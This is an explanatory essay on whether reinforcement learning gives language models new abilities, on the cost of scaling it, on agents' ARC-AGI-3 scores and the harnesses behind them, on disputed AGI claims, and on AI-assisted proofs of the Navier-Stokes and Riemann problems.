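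Sixteen answers are too few to show that this is a new ability, because a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in any of them. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that coverage can grow without new strategies. Coverage at 1,024 attempts depends on the problems that the language model solves about once in a thousand tries. If training makes a rare but valid strategy somewhat more common, the language model becomes likely to solve those problems within 1,024 attempts, and if training makes the strategy rarer, it becomes unlikely to. Their mathematical model assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can't show that training never creates new ones.

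The same difficulty affects the main evidence from agents. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent on top of an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, and found that the agent's best score in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. *KARL* takes this as evidence that training added abilities the base model lacked. That may be right, since Yue and colleagues thought reinforcement learning might do better on multi-step work, but the base models they tested often needed far more than sixteen attempts to catch up. The opposite claim, in *What Broke & Why* (2026), that reinforcement learning "does not expand" abilities has even weaker support. It comes from an experiment costing about three dollars, on one 14-billion-parameter model after 200 training steps. Training raised success on one attempt by 2.1 points, but the base model was ahead when both were given 64 attempts.

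Part of the trouble is that "already had the ability" has no natural cut-off. A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so in principle it could already write any proof. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that standard training can't produce an output whose starting probability is exactly zero, but this rules out almost nothing. In practice, the limit is the number of attempts a developer can pay for, because there is nothing to reinforce if no attempt in the group succeeds.

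*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can lead to new abilities by improving simple skills that the model can already practise, which the model then combines into solutions it couldn't have produced before. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake is fatal. A model that gets each step right 40% of the time completes the task about once in 90 million attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 12% of attempts. Agents' work consists of long chains of steps like this, where more reliable steps can make a practically impossible task feasible, so the distinction between reliability and ability may not mean much for them.

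The steps do need to be within the model's reach. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that in many cases the base model must already produce the right sort of answer often enough for training to succeed. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which more detailed rewards helped models learn problems they had never solved in the initial sampling. It also finds problems that models fail to learn even though they sometimes earn the reward. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. That seems about right, and it means reinforcement learning depends on pretraining to make the model competent enough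 that useful new behaviour is within reach.

### Should the reward come first?

The trouble may lie in the pretraining. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in an ICML position paper, *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, that learning to predict text gives a model mediocre reasoning habits that are hard to change. Most text records people's conclusions but not how they reached them. A model that reads sums such as "5 + 3 = 8" can improve its predictions by learning that an equals sign follows the second number, without learning to add. Reinforcement learning then starts from these habits, and a penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the new model close to them.

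Their precedent is Go, where AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from reward. AlphaZero skipped the human games and became the stronger player. The two programs also differed in other ways, so Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a small 9×9 board. An agent trained by reward from the start won every game against one that only imitated games by 100 top players. Against agents that imitated first and then learned from reward, it won 66% of games when their drift penalty was mild and 92% when it was strict.

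These results are evidence against the penalty more than against the imitation. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could eventually play equally well, but argue that language models need the penalty because they otherwise drift into gibberish that happens to score well. However, gibberish rarely scores well when a program checks the final answer. Khatri and colleagues left the penalty out, as several developers had in large-scale runs, and their models kept improving for up to 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip).

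Han and colleagues also tested whether models can apply their reasoning to unfamiliar programming languages. They used Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Befunge, whose programs run around a two-dimensional grid. The prompt explained the rules and gave worked examples. The tasks, such as printing a two-letter word or sorting five items, would be trivial in Python, but the six models averaged about 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge.

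*General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, an earlier version of the paper, gives each model's Brainfuck scores. With ten examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o1 printed the word correctly 65% of the time and GPT-4o 13%. On copying a five-character input, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o zero. Both failed almost entirely at sorting, where o1 scored 1%. Of the six models, only o1 had extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, which was added after ordinary pretraining. The best Brainfuck results therefore came from the training method the paper proposes replacing. In Befunge, however, o1 did no better than the other models and failed every attempt at the two harder tasks.

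*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a harder test of 80 problems in each of five obscure programming languages. The top models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript. Their best score in any obscure language was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 with up to five tries and error messages between tries. No model solved any problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels, and none solved any problem in Whitespace, a language in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks count.

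A year of progress hadn't removed the weakness, but it's hard to say how much of it is a failure of reasoning. As Sharma and Chopra point out, the languages are difficult by design as well as rare. Most human programmers would also struggle to write a working sort in Brainfuck on their fifth try. The models also had to write the code directly, while an agent with a computer could try writing a translator from Python. Still, the test shows that skill at programming in Python carries over to other languages much less than the perfect scores might suggest.

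Even if Han and colleagues are right about the problem, their solution is a long way off. An agent that has learned nothing from text would have to find rewarded answers by chance, and with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶ possible answers just ten tokens long. In Go, even random play produces a winner, which gives the agent a reward to learn from. Han and colleagues acknowledge that starting from nothing is infeasible in ordinary language. They propose beginning with artificial tasks that use a handful of symbols, then gradually adding more. They would also keep knowledge in a separate memory, so that the reasoning part has to work with only a little information at a time. No one has shown that reasoning learned on these artificial tasks would carry over to English.

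### What one bit of feedback buys

Learning from reward is slow for another reason. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that each attempt provides very little to learn from. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in the verdict is

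$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail result provides 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, 0.81 bits at 25% and only 0.14 bits at 2%, since an expected failure provides little information. In pretraining, the model is tested on every token, and Ord estimates that each one provides about 3 bits for most of the process. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it gets one bit receives 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For an agent that writes a million tokens on one job, the ratio is about three million.

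Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn less. He adds that partial credit can provide more than one bit, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a solution worked, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He suspects that the main drawback will be a loss of breadth. Pretraining on everything gave models abilities that nobody had planned, whereas reinforcement learning may mostly improve the abilities developers choose to train.

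The evidence is mixed on whether training a model on one skill improves its other skills. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on maths always improved maths, but the same training had opposite effects on Qwen and Gemma in many other tasks, improving one model and worsening the other.

### Ord's reading of the charts

Later in October 2025, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated how much improvement developers get for their compute, the amount of calculation they pay for. His main evidence was a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot scores on AIME problems, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute the finished model uses to think about its answers. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell that both were logarithmic and that each covered a 100-fold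 range.

A 100-fold increase in thinking raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic axis, the slope for training is close to half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% by training alone would therefore take four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much training. (Taking 33 points per 100-fold increase literally gives about 4,300 times, so the estimate is rough.) Ord checked this against a graph from the launch of o3, o1's successor, where 10,000 times more training compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

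He thinks developers put up with this exchange rate because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten hardly affects the bill. The arithmetic changes once the two are equal:

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute, relative to pretraining | Increase in the total from the row above |
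|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4's training already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and Ord guessed that other developers weren't far behind. He thought one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, but that it would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". After that, he expected models to improve mainly by thinking for longer, which raises the cost of each use.

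### Thin data and rising ceilings

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from a research group that tracks trends in AI, accepts part of this but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. That figure rests on a few points from graphs without numbers, for early models whose developers had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient. Better algorithms and more varied tasks have probably steepened the slope since.

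Epoch AI also argues that the high cost of longer thinking is temporary. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at roughly a third of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls 5- to 10-fold per year, but warns that cheap models may look better on benchmarks than they are. Falling costs help anyone willing to wait a year, but they help less at the frontier, where each new ability is expensive when it first appears.

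Another objection is that compute spent on training and compute spent on longer thinking aren't interchangeable. Longer thinking helps a given model only up to a point, and reinforcement learning raises that point. Nobody expects Grok 4 as it was before reinforcement learning to match the finished model just by running 100 times longer. Epoch AI agrees that training has opened up tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of thinking. Ord doesn't deny this, and says that in one early case, when reinforcement learning turned a base model into a reasoning model, it let the model make good use of answers about 30 times longer, and most of the gain came from that extra length. The exchange rate is therefore a poor guide to what training is worth, because it leaves out the extra thinking that training made useful.

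The lack of information can explain only part of the shallow slope. If reinforcement learning were 10,000 times less informative at every stage, its curve on a logarithmic graph would sit further to the right with the same slope. A shallower slope means that the returns get worse as training goes on. One possible cause is that answers get longer during training. If they lengthen steadily, total compute grows with the square of the number of updates, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates, which would halve the slope. In that case, developers could recover some of the loss by keeping answers short.

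Khatri and colleagues have much better data than a graph without numbers, although on far smaller models. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training runs and found that performance follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R* is the share of answers that are right after training with compute *C*, *R*₀ is the starting share and *A* is the ceiling. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs. For example, a model that starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60% and *B* = 1 scores 45% at *C*mid, 57% at ten times that compute and 59.7% at a hundred times. The largest run closely followed the curve fitted to its first half.

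The ceiling on reinforcement learning isn't fixed. Doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that the larger model matched a smaller one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Many other popular techniques changed only how fast the model approached its ceiling. So the gains from adding compute to one recipe do run out, as Ord would expect, but improving the recipe or the base model can start a new curve, as Epoch AI would expect. Khatri and colleagues measured all this on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. When Cheng and colleagues extended similar curves to programming and planning, the predictions were less reliable.

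Models have kept improving in 2026, and reinforcement learning seems to be part of the reason. OpenAI credits it, along with pretraining and alignment work, for GPT-6 Astra. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported in April that the training scores of its Muse Spark model rose in a straight line against the logarithm of reinforcement learning steps. This means that each equal gain required multiplying the total number of steps by the same factor, which fits Ord's forecast that further progress would take ever more compute. Outsiders can't tell whether developers are now using that much more compute or have avoided the need with better recipes, because developers don't publish how they divide their compute. Ord's claim that longer thinking was the only kind of scaling left looks shakier, since OpenAI counts pretraining among the sources of Astra's progress, though an advance in pretraining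 need not mean a bigger run.

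## How close do today's agents come on tests of general intelligence?

The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI agents learn unfamiliar games, rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. With software that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, the September score was 99.9%. Results on broader tests are more uneven, and nobody has tried some of the proposed tests of general intelligence on the newest models. AI systems have also produced proofs for mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, an achievement that is hard to measure with any of these tests.

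### Games without instructions

The test is run by ARC Prize, which Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop. The organization defines AGI as a system's ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

The games are turn-based puzzles on a two-dimensional grid, and nobody tells the agent the rules or the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that they test:

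- Exploration: the agent learns nothing about a game until it acts.
- Modelling: it has to turn what it sees into rules that predict what will happen next.
- Goal-setting: it has to work out what to aim for, with very few rewards to guide it.
- Planning and execution: it has to find a path to the goal and correct its course along the way.

One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In a side experiment that let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, the model wrote a small program to find its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. The official test doesn't provide a computer, so the model has to do all this in its reasoning and notes.

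An agent could solve many of these games by trying everything, so the score also depends on how many actions it takes. ARC Prize asked roughly 500 members of the public to play. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If that median is 40, an agent that finishes in 400 actions gets less credit than one that finishes in 40.

ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but a typical person wouldn't score 100%, because half of those who finish a level use at least the median number of actions, and some players never finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the play logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

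No leading model reached 1% when the test came out in March. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. Astra scored 62.7% in September. All these scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness.

### What the harness throws away

The standard harness is deliberately plain, so that models from different companies face the same conditions. When OpenAI reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol's play in it, the model seemed slow-witted, dwelling on each action and making little progress. This was partly because the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest moves.

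OpenAI then turned on two settings that its own products use. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises a long record so that its beginning isn't lost. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI obviously had an interest in a higher score, but the explanation is convincing, and ARC Prize saw a similar effect when it tested Astra both ways. Its "Provider Adapter" harness uses the two settings:

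| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far higher in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none" than in the first at maximum effort. The better score also cost less, at $18,817 for the best run compared with $26,098. Oddly, in the standard column, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with a little.

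Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage made this mistake, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the proper comparison, which is still a roughly eightfold rise.

For a comparison with people, though, the higher number seems fairer, because human players remember their plans between moves and the adapter gives Astra no hints about the games. ARC Prize responds that a future AGI should be able to manage in the plain harness, where the model decides what to write down and carry forward. That is also reasonable, since knowing what to remember is part of learning. The 37-point gap suggests that Astra's notes leave out a lot that it needs.

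TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level. The same model scores 30.2% in the standard harness. Some of the ability to solve these games may therefore have existed before Astra, and it is hard to tell how much of the rise is due to the newer model.

### Fewer moves than people

Astra in the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI agents learned to finish the games, because the agents would need to explore more. ARC Prize found that frontier models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have learned how a game works.

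Astra needs very little experience of a new game, whereas the Atari agents trained for the equivalent of 39 days and then couldn't cross an empty road. But Astra starts with everything it learned in pretraining and reinforcement learning, which the count of actions leaves out. Chollet's definition compares systems that have the same prior knowledge. The games are meant to need only very basic knowledge, which reduces the problem of unequal knowledge but doesn't remove it. A developer could also train a model on large numbers of similar puzzles, and this wouldn't show in the score.

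The people in the comparison also had different incentives. ARC Prize paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, but nothing extra for saving moves. They attempted about nine games each, which left about ten minutes a game, while Astra could deliberate at length before each action. A patient player trying to use as few moves as possible might do much better than the median, so "fewer moves than people" doesn't mean fewer than people could manage.

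ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change but declines to call it AGI. TNW quoted Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that involve no chance, unlike most of the world. In September, ARC Prize was still considering what its next test should measure. The candidates included whether a system can improve itself and whether it can innovate without a defined goal.

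### Ten abilities and one average

ARC-AGI-3 tests a small group of related abilities, while the psychometric definition from Hendrycks and colleagues covers a much broader set of ten. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories.

Those scores date from 2025, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Astra would presumably do better at reasoning about new problems. Its success at ARC-AGI-3 is much weaker evidence that it would do better at storing memories, because a model can keep notes within one game without being able to remember next month what it learned today.

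A total of 57% also sounds like more than half of the way to AGI, and it needn't be. An average can hide the complete absence of an ability. Take a system with only two abilities, which scores 100 on one and 0 on the other. The usual arithmetic mean gives it 50. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the root, gives it nothing:

$$\frac{100 + 0}{2} = 50, \qquad \sqrt{100 \times 0} = 0$$

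A system that scores 50 on both abilities gets 50 under either mean. So the lopsided system and the even one have the same arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean is zero if any one score is zero. The geometric mean makes sense when a task needs both abilities at once. For example, an assistant that reasons brilliantly but can't remember a client from one day to the next would be hopeless at many jobs.

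But the geometric mean is too sensitive near zero. If one score is 100 and the other rises from 0 to 1, the geometric mean jumps from 0 to 10, while the arithmetic mean rises by half a point. The geometric mean would also give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero, because neither could store new memories, so it would show none of the progress between the two models.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the worst of this by requiring a score of 100 for AGI. Lower scores can still mislead, because people naturally read them as a measure of how far a system has come towards AGI. The ten separate scores are more informative than any combination of them. Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework similarly divides general intelligence into separate faculties and compares AI systems with people on each one. An earlier DeepMind scheme, Levels of AGI, separates the breadth of a system's abilities from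 how well it performs, so a superb chess program doesn't count as partly general.

### "AGI has arrived"

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described Astra's release as the beginning of the AGI era. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, therefore compared what is known about Astra with tests that researchers have proposed.

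It found large gaps in the evidence and no generally accepted test of AGI. The comparison relies on earlier GPT models for both Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain. Other proposals include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which requires a machine to do the jobs that people are paid for. The coffee test involves physical skill, which a language model alone doesn't have.

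The results OpenAI did publish vary a lot. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. These percentages aren't on a common scale, so they can't show that Astra is worse at computer use than at mathematics. They do show that it still failed many tasks.

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and GDPval is its benchmark for such work. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), OpenAI gave no GDPval result for Astra, so the company's president is claiming AGI without the most obvious evidence under its own definition.

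Independent tests give the claim little support. TNW reports that Astra scored 67 at its launch on the research firm Artificial Analysis's coding index, level with Claude Opus 5, even though Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 5 scored 30.2% under the same conditions. Astra also did worse than its predecessor on a test weighted towards economically valuable tasks. The ability to learn unfamiliar games quickly is evidently not the main thing that limits a coding agent.

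OpenAI has since released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In early December, thezvi wrote in the weekly newsletter *AI #197* that it was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. This is one experienced user's opinion, but it fits the pattern.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about AI, answered Huang by pointing to a test he had devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. It consists of ten very different tasks, and according to AGI Society, success at eight or more would be strong evidence of general intelligence. The tasks include learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

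AI systems have probably come closest on the video games and are further from writing a prize-worthy book. Besides ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed a challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended.

Marcus is right to insist on breadth, which a single benchmark can't establish. But his test is much harder than the psychometric one. Hardly anyone could win a Pulitzer, so a system could fail several of his tasks and still match an ordinary adult at everything an ordinary adult does. His test is a reasonable answer to Huang, who stated no standard for his claim, but it wouldn't refute someone who used Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI.

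### The Navier-Stokes equations

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven "Millennium Prize" problems. By the beginning of September 2026, mathematicians had solved one. One of the remaining six concerns the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop, in finite time, a singularity, a point where the equations break down.

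On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a singularity can form. In the proof, a smooth outside force drives a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's energy stays finite. A vortex then spirals inwards and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster. The Clay Institute states the problem in four versions, and OpenAI said it had proved the two in which smoothness fails.

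The proof came from an internal OpenAI model, not the Astra model on sale. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes the company calling it "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes the run. On 1 September OpenAI set the model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. It began with about 100 agents and increased the number to as many as 10,000, which exchanged 2.7 million messages over some 88 hours. The Navier-Stokes work alone produced about 130 billion tokens, which would take a person around 700 years to read without a break, and cost millions of dollars.

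AI agents have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, according to Quanta's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. But Quanta reports that the agents didn't choose the problem and that they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

Two outsiders, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were close behind or, on some questions, ahead. They had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, explains that their approach built on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster said that OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work, and he asked whether it had trained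 its model on their sessions. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models.

The dispute matters for measuring ability as well as for assigning credit. If the model had absorbed some of the pair's ideas during training, the result would be weaker evidence that it can find a new approach. Outsiders currently cannot determine whether it did.

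OpenAI published the proof as a paper and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem and the paper contains something different, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Turning a written proof into checkable form is one of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, and this run is doubtful evidence that AI can do it reliably.

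Buckmaster and Alpöge returned to the problem in November and say that a new AI-assisted write-up closes a loophole in OpenAI's proof (Shaw, 2026, *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof*). Nobody outside their team had checked the write-up by 22 November, according to *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* in the Hindustan Times.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers. The function takes in complex numbers, which can be pictured as points on a plane. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other points lie on the vertical line where the first coordinate is one half. If so, the number of primes below a given number stays as close as possible to the formula that estimates it.

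In August, someone asked Claude to tackle the hypothesis. Claude produced a new result about these zeros, but Anthropic acknowledged that it "couldn’t resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself". On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude.

Alpöge chose to start from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov's argument uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations, and he credits Claude with calculating how many the argument needed. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied, and that he warned his summary of them "might make zero sense".

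He published no ordinary paper with it, only 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. They had checked four things:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is right. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics for Lean.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reported doing this and getting the same file.
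3. The code proves that statement and no other. Lean can confirm that an argument establishes the theorem written at the top of a file, but it can't tell whether that theorem is the famous one. Volunteers therefore put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and compared it with Alpöge's theorem using two independent tools.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false argument, provided that standard set theory is sound.

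This check is about as thorough as possible without anyone understanding the proof. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the comparison tools matched all five of the library's main theorems, including a generalised hypothesis for the Dirichlet functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. A few more checks were still running on 22 November.

Luke Sernau and collaborators have since cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original, and the shorter version has passed several independent checks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The shorter proof should make it easier for people to learn the new ideas.

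The Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medalist, was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

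### How general is a system that can prove theorems?

Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise a model's psychometric score if the model already had full marks for mathematics, as GPT-5 did in 2025, because the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult. This is partly a limitation of the scale, but it also reflects what "general" means, since exceptional ability in one subject doesn't make up for being unable to remember what happened the day before.

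Claude is a more general system than Deep Blue, which could only play chess. It is a language model that people also use to write software and answer questions, and it reached this result without being designed only for number theory. The result is evidence that the training behind language-model agents can produce very high levels of skill in at least one intellectual field that isn't a game. It also counts against the view that such systems can only rearrange what people have already proved, because Claude helped to settle a question that had been open since 1859.

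Mathematics is also unusually favourable for agents because a program can check a proof. This makes the subject well suited to reinforcement learning and lets thousands of agents discard their own mistakes. In physics that same month, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at both Stanford and OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra to develop a quantum theory of gravity. Physicists are still arguing about whether the theory is any good, and VentureBeat notes that his preprint, unlike the proofs in Lean, remains unverified.

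Even in mathematics, a computer can't check everything. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether its Lean statements matched the mathematical claims. Human experts, by contrast, had vetted the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

Critics also object that OpenAI found its Navier-Stokes proof by brute force and skipped the careful work that would help other people understand it, according to a *Wired* article cited in The Week's *Proof*. They have a point about understanding, but the objection is weaker as an argument against the system's intelligence, because trying every possible proof in turn would get nowhere in 88 hours, even with 10,000 agents. The amount of output does make it hard to call the system an efficient learner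 in Chollet's sense, though the only human baseline is the roughly 90 years in which mathematicians didn't solve the problem.

It is harder to tell how much the systems depended on human ideas. Alpöge supplied the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. A third Millennium problem concerns Yang-Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. The first half of the problem is to prove that the theory makes mathematical sense. OpenAI announced such a proof in October, and on 10 November a committee of five outside physicists said it was satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The committee checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem, but it doesn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI hasn't released.

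This proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If Witten is right, the AI did a great deal of highly skilled work using an approach that a person had already developed. Most human mathematicians work this way too, so it hardly counts against the system's ability, but it shows less independence than many people expect of a general intelligence.

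The second half of the problem, the mass gap, is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten knows of no earlier work that could guide an AI to a solution, and he guesses, "at the risk of possibly sounding foolish", that one is "pretty far off". If an AI system proved the mass gap soon without being given a strategy, it would be much harder to argue that people still have to supply the ideas.

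## What can today's agents still not do?

Today's agents don't learn lastingly on the job. A company that uses Claude for a year will have the same trained network at the end as at the start, unless Anthropic releases a new one. Agents also need far more training data than a person does, and they fail too often on long jobs to work unsupervised. They have little physical skill and are poor judges of what is worth doing. Researchers disagree about which of these gaps will close with more training and which need a new method.

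### Learning on the job

Training sets a model's weights, or parameters, and the developer then freezes them. After that, users can change what the model reads but not its weights. Freezing helps with quality control, because a model that kept changing would no longer be the one the developer tested. It also prevents catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what the model had already learned.

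A toy network shows how this happens. It multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds up the results. The weights are 1, 1 and 0, so it correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1, 0). Now it has to learn to give 3 for the input (1, 0, 1), where it currently gives 1. Standard training adjusts every weight that affects the new answer, so the first and third weights go up by 1 each. The new answer is right, but the answer to the old input has risen from 2 to 3 because the adjustment was based only on the new input.

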